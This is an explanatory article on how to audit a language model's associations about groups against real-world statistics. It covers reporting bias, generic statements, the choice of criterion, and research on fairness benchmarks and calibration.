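# Testing whether a language model's associations reflect the world or the way people write about it

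## How a model can learn a pairing that the world does not contain

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text, from which they learn associations, meaning tendencies to link a group, an idea or a political position with some attribute. A model may link nurses with women, for instance, or a party with the rich. An association may match how often the two things go together in the world, or it may match a discourse framing, which is a pattern in how often and in what light writers pair them. That framing may differ a good deal from the facts. Anyone who audits a model for bias needs to know which of the two an association reflects, but can seldom tell from the model's output alone.

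### Four possible sources of one figure

Suppose a model puts the share of women among registered nurses in the United States at 90%. That is close to the true share, which was 87.3% of about 3.5 million nurses in 2025, according to the annual averages in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. A criterion is a real-world figure like this one that can be used to check an association.

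The model may have learned the real share of nurses who are women, perhaps from documents that quote the statistics. Its answer could also come from text frequency, meaning how often writers mention two things together, since a great many sentences about nurses go on to use "she". It could come from public belief, since people who think of nursing as women's work express that opinion in their writing. Or it could come from post-training, in which developers tune the model after its training on raw text, using example answers and human or AI feedback.

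For most associations these sources agree, because they influence one another. Most nurses are women, so the public expects a nurse to be a woman, writers choose their pronouns accordingly, and the people who write example answers share the same expectations. An answer of 90% fits all four sources, so an auditor learns very little from it. Auditors learn more from cases where the sources differ. The same table puts women at 41.7% of physicians, excluding a few specialties it lists separately. If the public believed the share was about 20%, an answer near 42% would point to the real share and an answer near 20% to public belief.

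### From next words to associations

During training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next, so the penalty shrinks as *p* rises. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection of text.

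Suppose the collection holds 1,000 passages that open with "The nurse said that", of which 800 continue with "she" and 200 with "he". The average penalty over these passages is lowest when the model gives "she" a probability of 0.8 and "he" a probability of 0.2, matching the proportions in the text. The calculation doesn't use the proportion of women among actual nurses. If writers used "she" in 95% of these passages, the best probability for "she" would be 0.95.

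The same procedure can still teach a model the true share. Its training text also contains official statistics, newspaper reports about staffing, and arguments in which one person corrects another's numbers. A model best predicts the next word after "the proportion of registered nurses who are women is" if it has learned the proportion. The same model can therefore make skewed associations in one kind of sentence and give an accurate figure in another.

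Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five models released between 2018 and 2023, before any post-training. They gave each model pairs of sentences that differed only in who did what to whom, and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the more plausible one. When one event was impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the models chose correctly 96% of the time on average. When both events were possible but one was more usual, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", the models averaged 78% and people 95%. Claims about groups are nearly always of this second type, since they concern what is more or less common.

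Kauf and colleagues also found that the individual words in a sentence affected its probability more than the plausibility of the event did. A model may assign a sentence a high probability simply because its words were common in the training data. Current models are far more capable than the old ones tested, but the warning against reading raw sentence probabilities as judgements still applies. The same paper lists obstacles to learning about events from text, including one that more capable models do not remove because it lies in the text itself.

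### Reporting bias

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, examined programs that mined text for general knowledge by counting. The designers of these programs assumed that the more often a statement appears, the more likely it is to be true. Gordon and Van Durme argued that this assumption fails systematically. The philosopher Paul Grice had proposed, as a "maxim of quantity", that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so they leave out whatever the listener can supply. They also choose topics that people find interesting. Text therefore underreports the obvious and overreports the unusual, and a program that treats counts as real-world frequencies reproduces this distortion. Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them.

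Their evidence came mainly from word counts in about a trillion words of web text, where how often something is mentioned can differ greatly from how often it happens. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Writers described people as late about fifteen times as often as on time. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and aeroplanes about once every 80 million miles, yet the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Knext, a program that turned sentences into general claims, produced "a person may have eyes" nearly a million times and "a person may have a spleen" fewer than 1,600 times.

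This kind of skew can also affect conclusions about groups of people. Gordon and Van Durme cite a report by Douglas Lenat about Cyc, a large knowledge base built largely by hand. Cyc at one point inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its records included only famous people from earlier times.

Reporting bias does not always run in one direction, which makes it harder for an auditor to correct. Gordon and Van Durme proposed that people also report unsurprising things if they care about them, such as deaths in a forest fire, and omit rare things if they are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's left arm. What people report also depends on the genre, so a sports page and an encyclopedia distort the world in different ways.

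Text contains indirect clues about what is normal, but a simple count misses them. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break, and a remark that a tree had no branches implies that most trees have them. Gordon and Van Durme suggested that programs should look for such constructions, but left open whether reporting bias sets an upper limit on what anyone can learn from text. Their argument concerned programs that count, but a neural network trained to predict the next word can in principle use the indirect clues too.

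### The colour of bananas

Colour offered a clear test, because people agree on the colour of a banana but rarely mention it. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) noted that "green banana" is over four times as common as "yellow banana" in a huge collection of digitised books. Writers have a reason to mention a banana's colour when it is green.

To measure the effect of reporting bias, Paik and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours, then compared the ratings with counts from text and with the predictions of language models of the time (GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT). Writers mentioned a colour in under 6% of references to objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, compared with 20% for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts. For the single-colour objects, the models' predictions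 matched the skewed text counts more closely than the human ratings, with average correlations of 0.63 and 0.40 respectively. Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits training on text alone, and found that a model trained on images as well as captions did better.

A year later, results from much larger models made the conclusion look too strong. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) ran the test on models including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. For single-colour objects, picking the colour the text mentions most often gives the right answer 44% of the time. With five solved examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 reached 82% and the largest PaLM 81%.

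Without those examples, the largest PaLM's predictions over all 521 objects still correlated more strongly with the text counts (0.66) than with human judgement (0.46). With five examples, the correlation was 0.60 with the text counts and 0.66 with human judgement, and the largest GPT-3 showed the same reversal. So the larger models had acquired information about typical colours that the phrase counts did not contain, but whether their predictions reflected it depended on the prompt.

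Liu and colleagues could not say where the information came from. The models may have learned what "most" means and that writers seldom combine it with unusual colours. They may also have memorised longer passages that state the typical colour, which a count of two- and three-word phrases would miss. Both models are now several generations old, but the experiments still show that reporting bias can pass from text into a model and that a capable model can partly overcome it.

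### Female carpenters

If writers mention what is unusual about people, as they do with bananas, they should write "female carpenter" and "male nurse" but plain "carpenter" for a man and plain "nurse" for a woman. Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, tested this on about 119 billion words of Reddit discussion, up to July 2019, and 3 billion words of English Wikipedia from April 2023. They took 37 occupation nouns, used a grammatical parser to find every case in which a word such as "male" or "female" modified one of them, and compared the results with US labour statistics for 2023.

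The test measured how lopsided each occupation is as 1 − *H*, where *H* is the entropy of the split between men and women. This measure is 0 for an evenly split occupation and 1 for one that is all male or all female. If writers mention gender because it is surprising, they should do so more when writing about lopsided occupations.

How unevenly an occupation was split between men and women barely predicted how often writers mentioned gender, with a correlation of 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia. On Reddit, the share of women in an occupation was a better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.5. Writers there added both "male" and "female" more often in occupations where women predominate. Carpentry is more lopsided than nursing, yet Reddit users attached a gender to "nurse" more than five times as often as to "carpenter". The pattern was weak on Wikipedia. Ju and colleagues suggest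 that people regard women's occupations as more gendered in general.

| Occupation | Women among workers, 2023 | "Female" as a share of gender labels, Reddit | "Female" as a share of gender labels, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairdresser | 93% | 48% | 52% |
| Nurse | 88% | 33% | 58% |
| Lawyer | 39% | 60% | 86% |
| Chief executive | 29% | 69% | 91% |
| Carpenter | 3.5% | 41% | 35% |

The counts are consistent with a narrower version of the banana effect. In 35 of the 37 occupations, the minority sex has a larger share of the gender labels on Reddit than of the jobs. If the people under discussion resemble the workforce, which is uncertain, a woman who works as a carpenter is much more likely to be labeled by gender than a man who does. The study rules out, at least for these collections, the simpler rule that writers mention gender more when one sex dominates an occupation.

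Either way, the labels are a poor measure of how many chief executives are women. A model that relied on them would put the share at well over half. Pronouns and first names also indicate gender, so an auditor who counted those might get a different answer from the same text. Researchers who want to attribute a model's error to its training text therefore have to specify which pairing they counted and in which collection, and preferably compare the model with the text it was trained on.

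### What post-training adds

Text is only part of what shapes a model's associations. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) compared ten models' stories about workers in 106 occupations with labour statistics and with people's ratings of how male or female each occupation seems. The median occupation was 47% male in the statistics and 57% male in the ratings, but below 20% male in every model's stories. Neither the real share of men nor public belief explains a level that low.

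Post-training is an obvious possible source of such pairings. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) examined it directly in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, using OLMo 3, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. They asked each copy for stories about people in 15 occupations without stating the person's gender. Compared with the model before post-training, the odds of a female character were 2.3 times as high after the first stage, 2.8 times after the second and 3.1 times after the third. If the starting model had written about women half the time, the final model would do so about 76% of the time. The order of occupations from more male to more female stayed largely the same, so post-training made female characters more common overall without removing the stereotypes.

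The cause of the shift remains unclear. In the example answers used for the first stage, female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too little to explain it. Most of the 15 occupations also appeared mainly with men in those answers. Even before any post-training, the model assumed more women than the labour statistics show in nearly all of 84 occupations. Part of the first jump may come from a difference in prompts, because the untuned model needed different wording.

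Not all audits find the same skew. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) pooled several models' invented personas for 41 occupations and found too few women in male-dominated occupations and too many in female-dominated ones. These audits used different models and forms of request, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

### What it means for an estimate to be calibrated

An estimate of a group's share is calibrated when it matches the real frequency. About 873 of every 1,000 registered nurses in the US workforce are women, so a model's estimate is calibrated if it gives an 87% probability that a nurse drawn at random from that group is a woman. An estimate of 97% would correctly imply that most nurses are women, but it would overstate their share by about ten points, implying 30 men per 1,000 nurses instead of about 127.

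A calibrated belief also has to change correctly when the evidence changes. If the model is told that the person is a paramedic, its estimate of the probability that the person is a woman should fall to about 28%, the share of women among paramedics in the Bureau of Labor Statistics table. Behavioural tests can check whether it does. "Belief" here means a pattern in what a model does across questions and circumstances, and doesn't imply that the model has any inner experience of believing, or that it lacks one.

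## Turning an association into a claim that can be checked

"Nurses are women" could mean that all nurses are women, that most are, or that women are more common in nursing than in other jobs. It is neither true nor false until someone specifies which meaning is intended. To compare a model's association with the world, an auditor therefore has to rewrite it as a specific claim. The auditor should do this before looking up any figures, because otherwise they could pick whichever reading makes the model look right or wrong.

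### Six choices

The auditor has to choose a group, an attribute, a population, a place, a year and a quantity. Here the group is nurses and the attribute is being a woman. The population might be people working as registered nurses, which leaves out nursing assistants and retired nurses who still hold a licence. The quantity can be a share, or a difference or ratio between two groups. A word like "most" also needs a threshold, such as more than 50%.

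The United States had 3,535,511 registered nurses in 2024, of whom 87.8% were women, according to Data USA's *Registered nurses*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 76.0 million employed women and 85.3 million employed men that year. The nursing and employment figures come from different surveys, so any calculation that combines them is approximate. Women make up 85% of nurses worldwide, according to a World Health Organization report covered in The Week's *International Nurses Day* (2025). But men outnumber women in nursing in 15 of the 150 countries that supplied figures, according to Down To Earth's *New WHO report warns of worsening global nursing shortage*.

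| Version of the claim | Figure | True? |
|---|---|---|
| All registered nurses in the US were women in 2024 | 87.8% | No |
| Most registered nurses in the US were women in 2024 | 87.8% | Yes |
| Women were more common among US registered nurses than among other US workers in 2024 | 87.8% against about 46% | Yes |
| Most employed women in the US were registered nurses in 2024 | About 4% | No |
| Most of the world's nurses are women | 85% | Yes |
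| Most nurses are women in every country | Men outnumber women in 15 of 150 countries | No |

The gap between two groups can look large or small depending on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. About 4.1% of employed women and 0.5% of employed men in the US were registered nurses, a difference of less than four percentage points but a ratio of about eight to one. This ratio measures representativeness, meaning how much more common an attribute is in one group than in a comparison group. A high ratio doesn't imply a high share, since about 96% of employed women had other jobs.

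Other claims concern averages. Martin (2016), in *Are Stereotypes Accurate?*, discussed a textbook that asked what percentage of a group must fit a stereotype for it to count as accurate. Martin pointed out that scientists who say "men are taller than women" set no such percentage and just compare the average man with the average woman. A person can still get the average right and the spread wrong, such as by believing that 90% of men are within a thousandth of an inch of the average height. Martin thinks everyday stereotypes are only about averages, but offers no data on this. Without settling this, an auditor can write one claim about the average and another about the spread, then check both.

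### Generic statements

Many associations come as sentences with no number or quantity word, such as "nurses are women" or "mosquitoes carry disease". Linguists call these generics. Whether people accept a generic depends only loosely on how many members of the category fit it. People agree that "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1% of them do. Few people agree that "books are paperbacks", even though most books are.

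The psychologists Bian and Cimpian used these examples to criticise Lee Jussim, a social psychologist who had argued in a 2012 book that stereotypes are largely accurate. Jussim's evidence came from studies that asked people to estimate figures for groups and compared the estimates with real data. Bian and Cimpian argued that if stereotypes are generics, such studies can't show that stereotypes are accurate, because someone can know the percentages and still hold the generic belief. For example, many people would agree that Asians are good at maths but not that Asians are right-handed, even though they know that more Asians are right-handed than good at maths.

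Bian and Cimpian also argued that if stereotypes are beliefs about percentages, they may be accurate but have less influence. In an experiment they cite, whether people accepted a generic statement about a category predicted what they expected of an unfamiliar member better than their percentage estimates did, with an effect 53% larger.

Generics can also mislead listeners. People accept them on little evidence, but when participants in a 2010 experiment heard an unfamiliar generic, most assumed it applied to more than 90% of the category. Bian and Cimpian concluded that generic stereotypes are often inaccurate.

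Jussim replied in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. He objected mainly that Bian and Cimpian had no data on how many stereotypes are generics, and added that they had little evidence of what people mean by generics. Jussim would agree that "Alaska is cold" while knowing that Juneau, the state capital, often reaches 70°F, so agreeing with a generic need not mean believing that it always holds. He accused them of a "processistic fallacy", his term for showing that a mental process could cause errors and assuming, without checking, that it does. He also argued that if people knew little about the statistics of groups, their estimates would be unrelated to the real figures, whereas many studies had found a strong relation.

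That last argument doesn't refute Bian and Cimpian, who accept that people often know the percentages but claim that people use them less than they use generics. But Jussim is right that they hadn't shown how many stereotypes are generics, and experiments about mosquitoes can't show that.

If Bian and Cimpian are right, a model's agreement with "nurses are women" is weak evidence of what percentage of nurses it would estimate are women, and the model may not use even a good estimate when judging a particular nurse. If Jussim is right, an auditor has no grounds for reading the agreement as "all nurses are women" and marking it wrong. An auditor can account for both points by asking the model whether it agrees with the generic statement, what percentage it would estimate and what it would conclude about an individual, and by scoring only the percentage against the real share.

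The philosopher Jacob Stegenga proposed a way to list what a generic might be claiming. Stegenga (2024), in *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes*, writes *P*(*F*|*G*) for the probability that a member of group *G* has feature *F*, and distinguishes five forms:

- A universal generic claims that every member has the feature, so *P*(*F*|*G*) = 1. "Dogs are mammals" is an example.
- An absolute generic claims that most members have it, as in "dogs have four legs". *P*(*F*|*G*) has to exceed some threshold of at least 0.5, which depends on the context.
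- A relative generic claims that the feature is more common in the group than in a comparison group, as in "dogs give birth to live young". This is a claim about representativeness.
- A unique capacity generic claims that only this group has the feature, so *P*(*G*|*F*) = 1. One kind of transmissible cancer, for example, occurs only in dogs.
- A capacity generic claims that at least one member has the feature, so *P*(*F*|*G*) > 0, as in "dogs are violent".

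"Nurses are women" is true as an absolute, relative or capacity generic, but false as a universal or unique capacity one. Stegenga argues that stereotypes spread partly because people confuse these forms. A speaker may mean that a trait is somewhat more common in one group, and a listener may take them to mean that most of the group has it. An auditor can make the same mistake by testing a model's relative claim as an absolute one.

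Stegenga also thinks a generic implies that the group has the feature for some fairly stable reason. That would explain why people reject "books are paperbacks", since nothing about books requires soft covers. If so, statistics can confirm only part of a stereotype. Most US nurses are women, but it doesn't follow that women are naturally suited to nursing. That is a claim about causes, and an auditor would need different evidence to test it.

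Language models may attach different quantities to different generics. In *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) put "all", "most" or "some" in front of generics such as "tigers have stripes" and recorded which word made "stripes" easiest for the model to predict. With three models from Mistral, "all" and "most" were each the result for about 40% of ordinary generics from web pages and Reddit, and "some" was the result for most of the rest. In another set of 504 sentences about real and invented social groups, "all" was the most common result for negative stereotypes and "most" for positive ones.

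Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues take this as a sign of bias, but it may partly reflect how people write. Prejudiced writers often put "all" in front of an insult, and a model could learn the phrasing without estimating that the insult applies to everyone in the group. The negative sentences about real groups came from a collection of offensive texts, while the researchers generated the positive ones from groups' traditions and culture. When the sentence instead began with "people who are" followed by the group, "some" became the most common result for negative stereotypes about real groups, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a model treats a generic as the same quantity in every sentence.

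### Choosing a criterion

Once the claim is specific, the auditor needs a criterion to check it against. The model's answer and the criterion must refer to the same quantity. Suppose an auditor asks what share of nurses are women without naming a country, and the model gives the world figure, 85%. Scoring that answer against the US figure would create an error of nearly three points. Every kind of criterion also has weaknesses.

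Census officials try to count everyone, so a census has little or no sampling error. But the counts go out of date, some people are missed, and the form offers a fixed set of categories. Categories also cause problems in surveys. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its figures for the main racial groups don't add up to the total, because it doesn't publish data for every race. A model that classifies people of mixed race differently could differ from the table without being wrong about anyone.

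A survey covers only a sample, so its estimates have a margin of error, which can be very large for small populations. For one small population, the American Community Survey's *Sex by Occupation for the Civilian Employed Population 16 Years and Over* (2026) estimates 1,643 registered nurses, plus or minus 624. If a model put the number at 2,000, the survey could not show that it was wrong. For other nurses the estimate is 497, plus or minus 582, so the margin is larger than the estimate. Even for the whole country, the share of women among registered nurses was 87.8% in the 2024 figures above and 87.3% in the Bureau's table for 2025. That half-point gap could be a real change or just a difference between surveys, and an auditor shouldn't penalise a model for it.

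Self-reports depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. People tend to overstate how often they vote and understate how much they drink. Stereotypes may also affect how people rate their own personalities. A woman who has often heard that women are emotional may rate herself as more emotional for that reason, and a model that repeats the stereotype would then look accurate. Records of behaviour, where they exist, are usually a better check.

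Arrest figures are a poor criterion for offending because they also depend on what the police do. Suppose that in each of two groups, 100 of every 10,000 people commit a certain crime, and the police arrest 20 of those 100 in the first group and 40 in the second. The second group's arrest rate is twice as high, although both groups offend at the same rate. A model that gives the groups equal offending rates is right, but an auditor who used arrests as the criterion would mark it wrong. The auditor could test the model on arrest rates instead, or look for evidence that doesn't depend on arrests, such as surveys of victims. Victim surveys also have gaps, because victims don't always see the offender and the surveys can't include murder victims.

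### Questions about facts and questions about values

Some bias benchmarks don't define a good answer. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) divide benchmarks into three kinds. Descriptive benchmarks contain questions with factual answers. Normative benchmarks contain questions whose answers depend on a value, which the designers should state. Correlation benchmarks measure associations without specifying whether the output should match the world as it is or as it should be. One such benchmark compares the occupations a model gives when completing "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". If the occupations differ, the benchmark can't show whether the model is wrong about employment, because it contains no questions about employment.

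Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 papers that introduced fairness benchmarks and classified more than half of the benchmarks as correlation benchmarks. In 32 of the 37, a model could get a perfect score by treating all groups alike. Only three were fully specified and required the model to recognise a difference between groups.

They built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. Four are descriptive and cover religion, occupations, US discrimination law and grounds for asylum. The other four are normative and cover the harm of stereotyped assumptions, the harm of offensive remarks, efforts to increase a group's representation in an occupation, and cultural appropriation. In each benchmark, half the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them alike.

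The descriptive questions are good examples of specific claims. One is whether Togo or Sierra Leone had the higher percentage of Christians in 2010, with a third option that they were within 5% of each other. Another is which racial group was overrepresented among social and human service assistants in 2020 "by more than 10%" compared with its share of all workers. The 10% threshold is still ambiguous, because it could be relative or in percentage points. Women were about 47% of US workers in 2024, so an occupation that was 54% female would pass a relative threshold (about 52%) but not one in percentage points (57%).

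Wang and colleagues calculated two scores. Difference awareness is the share of correct answers on questions where groups really differ. Contextual awareness measures whether the model draws distinctions only where it should. It is the number of those correct answers divided by the total of those answers and the times the model picked a group when it should have treated the groups alike. A model with 700 correct answers out of 1,000 on the first kind of question and 300 wrong picks on the second would score 0.7 on both. Random guessing would score about a third.

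They tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The researchers then tried four published prompts for reducing bias on three of the larger models, one of which told the model that taking protected characteristics into account was illegal. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. The drop was largest on the normative benchmarks, but it also appeared on the factual ones. After a prompt to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. The asylum questions were an exception. The results show that a model can give a wrong answer about a group even though it has the right information.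 They don't show what would happen if developers retrained a model to reduce bias, since the researchers only added instructions to a prompt, and all ten models are now old.

Disagreeing with the benchmark on a normative question is not a factual error. One set of these questions rests on the principle that an assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype. Someone who rejects that principle could reasonably answer differently, so Wang and colleagues advise against averaging the eight scores.

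### Accuracy and evenness in Fact-or-Fair

A model can describe a group accurately and still judge its members unfairly, so *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests accuracy and fairness separately. It uses 19 US statistics on economic, social and health topics, such as weekly income and life expectancy. The objective queries define a statistic and ask which sex, or which of four racial groups, has the highest or lowest value. The subjective queries describe a situation and ask the model to choose a person. For example, a supermarket guard considers which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a recent shoplifting. The query gives each person's name, age, gender and race, and the researchers want the model's choices to be random with respect to group.

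On the objective queries, six language models were right 84% to 97% of the time about sex but only 40% to 55% about race, where guessing would give 25%. On the subjective queries, their choices were close to even. But when the prompt stated which race had the highest rate of something, the models picked a person of that race 44% to 53% of the time on the matching questions, against 25% by chance. This is better described as a breach of Huang and colleagues' fairness principle than as a cognitive error, which is their term for it. When a model must choose one of four strangers and has almost no other information, using a group's rate can be statistically sound, whether or not it is fair. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the objective queries are descriptive and the subjective ones normative.

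Huang and colleagues also proved that their two kinds of score limit each other. The factuality score, *a*, is the share of answers that are correct. The evenness score is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely they are spread over the options, scaled so that 1 means perfectly even and 0 means that the model always gives the same answer. Suppose a question has *k* options and the model picks the correct one with probability *a*. The remaining probability is 1 − *a*, and the answers are most even when it is divided equally among the other *k* − 1 options. The evenness score therefore cannot exceed

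−[*a* log *a* + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / log *k*.

With four options, a model that is right a quarter of the time can have an evenness score as high as 1. The maximum falls to about 0.90 if the model is right half the time, about 0.31 if it is right 90% of the time, and 0 if it is always right.

The proof is correct, but it applies only when both scores come from the same answers. A model could get facts about groups right and still treat individuals evenly by answering every objective query correctly and choosing at random on every subjective one. The models in the study came close to doing this for sex.

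Some of the criteria in Fact-or-Fair don't match the questions. Huang and colleagues define the crime rate as reported crimes divided by population, but they calculated it by dividing the number of offenders in each group by the group's population. Many reported crimes have no known offender, and one offender can commit several crimes, so a model could answer the question correctly as worded and be marked wrong. They also calculated obesity rates by averaging the rates of the states, which would give Wyoming as much weight as California unless they adjusted for population. The objective queries are only about which group is highest or lowest, so a model could exaggerate every difference between groups and still get full marks.

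### When no single figure will do

Some associations combine several claims with a judgement. Suppose a model links a political ideology, X, with danger. An auditor can separate out the claims that evidence bears on, although no statistic measures whether "X is dangerous".

One part of the association concerns what supporters of X do. A checkable version would be that, in a given country and decade, they committed politically motivated attacks at a higher rate than other adults. If 60 of 10 million supporters and 40 of 40 million other adults carried out attacks, supporters would make up 60% of the attackers, and their rate would be six times as high, at 6 per million against 1 per million. But 99.9994% of supporters would have attacked nobody. A model trained largely on news about attacks might confuse the true claim that most attackers support X with the false claim that most supporters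 of X are attackers. Checking the rate would require a count of supporters as well as attackers, and a rule for deciding who supports X that doesn't depend on whether the person was violent.

Another part concerns the doctrine's content. The auditor could claim that the movement's main texts call for violence against opponents or for an end to elections. To check this, the auditor would choose the texts in advance and have several readers classify the passages independently. The result depends on which texts are chosen, and it can't replace a finding about the movement's followers, who may ignore or reject the passages that matter most.

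Other claims concern the history of X, such as the claim that governments professing X killed more civilians per capita than comparable governments did. Researchers could check this against historians' estimates of deaths, including their ranges of uncertainty. There may be only a few such governments, and scholars may disagree about which of them really followed X. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that X caused the deaths, since war or poverty might have both brought those governments to power and led to the killing.

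Two people who agree on all of these figures can still disagree about whether 6 attacks per million supporters makes an ideology dangerous, how to weigh past killings against present conduct, and how far a doctrine is to blame for what its followers do. Those are value judgements, so an auditor shouldn't mark a model's position on them as accurate or inaccurate. The auditor can still test whether the model is consistent by describing another ideology with the same figures and checking whether the model applies the same standard.

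## Asking the model: estimates, typical cases and word associations

Once an auditor has a specific claim and a criterion, they must decide how to question the model. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 87% of US registered nurses are women when asked for a percentage, but makes the nurse a woman every time it is asked for a story about one. Both responses can be correct, but if the auditor scored the stories against the labour statistics, the model would seem to be wrong by 13 percentage points.

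### What a perfectly informed model would answer

| Method | Example | Answer from a perfectly informed model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | "What percentage of US registered nurses are women?" | 87% |
| Repeated question | "Is this nurse a man or a woman?", asked 1,000 times | "A woman" every time as a best guess, or about 870 times as a random draw |
| Next-token probability | The probability of "woman" as the next word of the answer | Close to 100% as a best guess, or 87% as a random draw |
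| Open-ended generation | "Write a short story about a nurse" | A woman every time as a typical case, or in 87% of stories if they should represent the workforce |
| Indirect association test | "Write Julia or Ben after each word: nurse, carpenter" | Julia for "nurse" every time |

"Is this nurse a man or a woman?" can be read as a request for a best guess or for a random draw. If 87% of nurses are women, a model that always answers "a woman" will be right about 870 times in 1,000, while one that answers "a woman" at random 87% of the time will be right only about 774 times (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.774). Always answering "a woman" is more accurate, but it doesn't show whether the model would estimate the share of women at 87% or 55%.

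Open-ended generation has a similar problem. A typical case is the single example a model produces when asked for one member of a category. If a model is asked for a story about a nurse, it is reasonable to make the nurse a woman. Over a thousand separate requests, the same choice is reasonable each time, because the model usually has no access to the other 999 stories, but the result could be a thousand stories with no male nurses.

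Only the direct estimate has the criterion as its right answer however the model interprets the question. But the model may have learned a statistic that has little effect on anything else it writes, so an auditor who wants to know how the model will behave in use also needs other methods.

### Ten datasets and two kinds of question

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) compares two of these methods on the same facts. It uses 169 tasks based on ten US datasets on subjects such as jobs, health, drug use, household finances, political views and arrests. The 75 simpler tasks concern how one variable varies with another, such as sex by occupation. The 94 harder ones concern how a yes-or-no outcome varies with a combination of two to five characteristics, such as diabetes by age, race and income.

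Plečko and colleagues used two methods to get estimates from the model. In the first, they asked about a person, such as whether someone aged 16 had ever used marijuana, with lettered options for yes and no. If the model gave the "yes" letter a probability of 0.01 and the "no" letter 0.03, they took its estimate to be 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. They averaged over different orders of the options. In the second, they asked for the probability directly. The model chose from 22 options (0%, 100% and twenty bands of five points each), and they took the midpoint of the chosen band as its estimate.

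To score a task, they added up the gaps between the model's probabilities and the real ones, weighting each group *x* by its share of the population:

*D* = Σₓ *P*(*x*) Σᵧ |*P*(*y*|*x*) − *P*ₘ(*y*|*x*)|

Here *P* is the real probability, *P*ₘ is the model's, and *y* runs over the possible answers. The score compares this distance with that of a baseline that knows almost nothing:

score = 100 × max(1 − *D*(model)/*D*(baseline), 0)

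One baseline gives every answer the same probability. For the harder tasks, Plečko and colleagues added a second baseline that always gives the answer that is more common overall, and they used whichever baseline came closer to the truth.

The score depends heavily on the baseline. If 87% of nurses are women and a model estimates 97%, its distance from the true split is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The model would score 73 against an even split, which has a distance of 0.74, but only 23 against the answer "always a woman", which has a distance of 0.26. A model can therefore score low on the harder tasks even when its error is fairly small.

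When Plečko and colleagues asked about a person, the best models averaged 22 out of 100 on the simpler tasks and 17 on the harder ones. When they asked for the probability, the best averages were 41 and 33. The open models included Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 7B, Phi-4 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on 63 of the harder tasks, asking only for the probability, and both did better than the open models.

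None of the models did well compared with a simple baseline, which gave the overall mean of each outcome for every group and averaged 46 points. If Plečko and colleagues had used this baseline as the zero point, every model would have scored close to zero. They conclude that language models have little knowledge of real-world distributions.

The scores of 22 and 17 are weak evidence for that conclusion, because a question about one person invites a best guess, and a perfectly informed model that answered "no" for every 16-year-old would lose points. The scores of 41 and 33 are better evidence, but the mean baseline is hard to beat because it is given the exact overall rate. A model could get every difference between groups right and still do worse than the baseline because it got the general level wrong. Methods that score errors in group differences and errors in the general level separately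 can show which kind a model makes.

A later study, *Population Fidelity* (2026), found something close to that pattern. Models reproduced some of the structure of the differences between demographic groups in 134 of 164 combinations tested. But a baseline that gave every group the same average answer was at least as accurate as the models in all but seven.

Plečko and colleagues also tried giving models more information. They trained two small models further on 2,500 short invented biographies per dataset, in which habits and illnesses occurred at their real rates, but saw no consistent improvement. They also gave GPT-4.1 web access for 11 tasks on which it had scored zero, and it still scored zero.

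### Is a next-token probability a population share?

Neither training on raw text nor post-training is designed to make a model's probabilities match population proportions, so an auditor needs another reason to treat a next-token probability as a population share.

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested models on prompts that contained the relevant numbers, so ignorance couldn't explain a wrong probability. In one example, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model completes the sentence with the colour drawn. "Red" should get a probability of about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

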